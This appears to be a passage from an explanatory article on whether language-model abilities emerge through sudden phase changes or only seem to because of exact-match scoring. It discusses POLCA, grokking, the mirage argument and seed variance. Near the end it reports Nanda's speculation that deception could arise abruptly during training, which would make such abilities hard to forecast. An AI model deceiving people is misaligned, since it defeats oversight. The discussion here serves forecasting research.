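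POLCA was tested on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer, as one would expect from Nanda's result, but it did not separate the tokens that needed a carry from those that did not. Only 51% of tokens in the best of these groups needed a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group, which shows that the carry had left a distinct trace in training that the ordinary curves did not reveal.

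Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted hidden breakthroughs, meaning groups whose sharpest change came on average after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. They found them in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. However, every curve has a sharpest change somewhere, and the definition sets no minimum size for it, so a small, late fluctuation can count as a breakthrough. With random directions, the figure fell to 3.1%, although carries still made up 90% of the best group.

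The English experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups showed sudden changes along a direction while their ordinary loss declined smoothly. Groups based on ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

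These hidden steps are a different kind of evidence from the drops in addition. Nanda's six curves show the network's actual loss on each digit, while a POLCA curve shows only the part of the loss that one direction accounts for. Movement in other directions can cancel changes in that part. In one direction of the Wikipedia model, the loss fell for one group of noun phrases while it rose for another. POLCA can find an abrupt change inside the network even when the network's predictions improve gradually.

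## The view that sudden gains come from the measure, and where the two views part

### The argument that emergent abilities are a mirage

Researchers call an ability emergent when they report it as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with a sharp rise in between. In an early example, a language model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. In 2022 Nanda counted such jumps as evidence for phase changes, reasoning that what happens across models of increasing size should also happen while a single model trains.

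In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed instead that the models improve steadily and that the jump comes from how researchers score the answers.

If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of getting a token right, p = e<sup>−loss</sup>, rises smoothly too. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. If an answer has L tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, exact-match accuracy is about p<sup>L</sup>, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). With six tokens, accuracy is 2% at p = 0.5, 53% at p = 0.9 and 94% at p = 0.99, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 3 to 0.6 to 0.06. All progress up to p = 0.5 therefore happens below 2% accuracy, where a small test would miss it.

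Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that errors are not independent, but they found that the formula roughly matched real results. They tested four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

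"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also looks beyond arithmetic, to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled there appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that is either 0 or 1. The paper's most persuasive experiment creates an apparent sudden gain by changing the measure. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily with size, but when success required getting several characters in a row right, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

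Schaeffer and colleagues conclude less than their title suggests. They say that language models may well have emergent abilities, but that the ones reported so far are probably artefacts of the analysis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Is edit distance a fair measure?

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic skill. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the gain is sudden, because the size of the numerical error is another graded measure that might also improve smoothly.

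Berti and colleagues also object that the plot with extra test questions has a logarithmic accuracy axis. On such an axis, a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than one from 1% to 10%. They consider the rise to nearly 100% a real jump in performance, however it looks on the plot.

The main weakness of the GPT-3 test as evidence about learning, which neither objection addresses, seems to be that edit distance adds up the errors on all the digits. If each digit went from unlearned to learned at a different model size, the total could still fall fairly evenly, especially with only four models to compare.

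### One addition run under both measures

A hypothetical training run on five-digit addition shows how this could happen. Suppose the network learns the six answer tokens one at a time, starting with the leading digit (token 0), and its accuracy on each jumps straight from chance to 100%. At chance, it gets token 0 right half the time and each other token right a tenth of the time.

| Tokens learned | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong digits | Aggregate loss |
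|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005% | 5.0 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 0.001% | 4.5 | 1.92 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.01% | 3.6 | 1.54 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.15 |
| 0 to 3 | 1% | 1.8 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 4 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| All six | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Exact-match accuracy is 0.1% when three ordinary digits are still at chance and 10% when one is, then rises to 100% once the model learns the last digit. On a linear axis, this looks like one late jump, while the per-digit losses show six drops. The number of wrong digits falls in fairly even steps, which would look like a smooth decline if measured only a few times at wide intervals.

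The formula p<sup>L</sup> also fits this run. When the network has learned three tokens, the aggregate loss of 1.15 corresponds to p = 0.32, and 0.32<sup>6</sup> is 0.1%, which matches the network's accuracy. The same calculation works in every row because multiplying the tokens' probabilities is equivalent to adding their losses. A good fit to the formula therefore doesn't show that the individual digits improved smoothly.

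On exact match, then, Nanda, who had himself warned about accuracy plots, has no quarrel with the mirage argument.

### Whether suddenness survives a continuous measure

Nanda's addition curves already plot cross-entropy, which has no threshold and falls with every small gain in the probability of the correct answer. The mirage argument assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly, but in Nanda's experiment the loss on each digit drops suddenly. Changing the measure can't remove those drops. The argument does weaken the support Nanda drew from emergent abilities in large models, since most of the reported cases relied on all-or-nothing scores.

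Some jumps in large models remain when the measure changes, however. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese. They recorded accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve markedly at the same point. The evidence from the Brier score is the least clear because the score had also been falling earlier, though Du's team argues that such a fall doesn't always mean the model is getting better at the task. In contrast, Schaeffer's team had found that the jumps on BIG-Bench by LaMDA, a Google language model, disappeared under the Brier score.

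The survey lists further cases where the change remains sharp under a continuous measure. In one, Gu and co-authors mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models memorised almost none of them until the biographies made up a large enough share of the data. The change was sharp even in validation loss. The choice of measure therefore seems to explain many reported jumps, but not all of them.

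### Gradual progress beneath the loss

A sudden drop in loss could still be the end of a gradual process inside the network. The best evidence for this comes from modular addition. A network fully trained on this task represents numbers as waves of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used those frequencies to define two new measures, which they applied to earlier stages of training.

Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the parts of the network's output that use those five frequencies to encode the sum. It shows how well the general method would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting those five frequencies from the output. Deleting them barely raises the loss if the network has memorised its examples, but raises it a lot if the network relies on the general method.

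In the first 1,400 passes through the data, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training loss and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network built the general circuit and relied on it more. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed the memorised solution.

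This is strong evidence that loss can stay flat while a network makes steady progress, but it doesn't carry over directly to the five-digit addition curves. The modular addition network trained on limited data, and its memorised solution kept test loss high while the circuit formed. A network trained on fresh data has no memorised solution to remove, so the plateau before each digit's drop needs another explanation. The 2023 paper gives only loss curves for five-digit addition, and computing the same two measures would require knowing the method the network uses for each digit.

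The closest evidence for fresh data is Gopalani and Hu's finding that the attention pattern improved during the plateau in their running-sum task. The earlier two-weight model also shows how both descriptions can be true. While the product u of the weights is small, it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its logarithm rises linearly from the start. The loss depends on u itself and hardly changes until u is large. Learning in this model is therefore gradual when measured by the logarithm of u and sudden when measured by the loss.

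### From training time to model size

Nanda watched one network over time, whereas the debate over emergent abilities concerns finished models of different sizes. Du's team linked the two. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 tasks at regular intervals during training. When they plotted performance against pretraining loss (the average loss on the training text), the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. They also trained another 28 models separately on different amounts of data, and these largely followed the curve too.

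On eight of the tasks, performance improved from the beginning. On MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems, all the models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Large models reach that loss sooner than small ones, which reach it late in training or never. So if every model trains on the same number of tokens, the ability seems to appear at a certain size.

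Du and colleagues report that performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2. The curve bends there, but it does not show the rapid fall and levelling off of a phase change. They did not test addition, and the models they compared had the same architecture, tokeniser and training text. Loss can stop predicting ability when the training text changes. The survey cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

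Another link is random variation between training runs. For each model size, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained at least 200 transformers on addition, changing only the random seed. The training sums used numbers with up to 35 digits, and the test sums used 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers in reverse order, with markers to help them line up the columns. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks getting most of the long sums right and others hardly any.

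As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. But the share of networks with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those networks. Someone who trained one network per size could have seen either a steady rise or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. There was still a minimum size, since single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, although they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on.

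The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest token loss in each answer, averaged over all answers. This measure has no threshold, but it is still largely all-or-nothing, like exact match, because one bad digit is enough to give an answer a poor score. In the invented run above, the highest loss would stay at 2.30 until the network had learned every digit.

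Their experiment with a language model avoids this problem. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 random ways and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the results again formed two clusters, which were still statistically clear when the team measured ordinary loss. A version with 1.5 billion parameters performed around or above chance in every run on the same mixture.

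Phase changes during training could produce such clusters. If the loss drops suddenly at a slightly different time in each run and all the runs stop at the same step, some runs will end before their drop. This is a guess about the addition networks, and it would not explain why a single layer always failed. The experiment also measures whether networks can handle longer sums than those they were trained on, which is different from learning each digit of a five-digit sum.

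Averaging over many models also smooths the trend. The survey describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 publicly ranked language models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve tests showed a sharp transition with model size. That agrees with Schaeffer's view of the overall trend, but we would also expect it if individual models improved suddenly at different sizes.

### Addition without visible steps

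In April 2026, a study seemed to show that transformers can learn addition without sudden jumps. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 300 million parameters to add numbers of up to nine digits. Accuracy on both training and test sums rose smoothly to nearly 100% with two optimisers and two seeds.

Their setup could hide steps like those Nanda saw. Each token held up to three digits, so a nine-digit answer was only three tokens long, and each token had 1,000 possible values. A network that learned the first digit of such a token would reduce the loss on it from 6.91 (ln 1,000) to 4.61 (ln 100), but its accuracy on that token would rise only from 0.1% to 1%. Fu's team plotted accuracy and did not report the loss for each token or digit. They also mixed numbers of one to nine digits, and if the network learned different lengths at different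 times, the average would be even smoother. The result shows that the overall curve for addition can be smooth, but not whether the curves for individual digits were smooth too.

The same study found a sudden improvement in three-digit addition, where every number was a single token. Only about 500,000 sums were possible, and the network went through them roughly 1,000 times. With one seed and the AdamW optimiser, test accuracy jumped long after training began, but with another seed the network never generalised. This is grokking on repeated data, so tokenisation alone can't explain the contrast with the nine-digit task.

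Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that every circuit forms in a phase change. Fu and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from a model's internal representation of that number, while a model of the same size trained on ordinary web text. The classifier's performance improved smoothly throughout training. However, a representation is only one part of a circuit, and the test does not show when the model began to use it.

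### What each view implies for forecasting

If the mirage argument is right, large models should be more predictable. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said there was no evidence that bigger models amount to more than the sum of their parts. A developer can predict when exact-match accuracy will rise, even if the rise looks abrupt, provided the loss per token on the task can be extrapolated. In the invented addition run, when five of the six tokens are perfect, the aggregate loss is 0.38 and accuracy is 10%, and neither number is enough to predict when the model will learn the last digit.

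Nanda suggested in 2022 that if most circuits form in phase changes, dangerous abilities such as deception could appear with little warning. Testing a model throughout training would help if it was clumsy at deceiving people before it became good at it, but not if it went quickly from never trying to being very good. He called this highly speculative and noted that such abilities may rest on many circuits, in which case they could still develop gradually, as overall skill at addition does.

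Measures of hidden progress might give earlier warning of sudden gains. However, Nanda's team could define restricted and excluded loss only after reverse-engineering the trained network, and they acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when a phase change would happen. Given Zhao's results, a forecast for a new model would also have to estimate both the probability that training succeeds and how well the model would perform if it did.

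The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues suggests another way to forecast when a model will learn a skill. If the time needed depends on how often the skill is useful, one could estimate that frequency from the training text. This would require identifying the skill in advance and knowing what it depends on. The method would not have helped with the digits of a sum, since every answer uses all of them.
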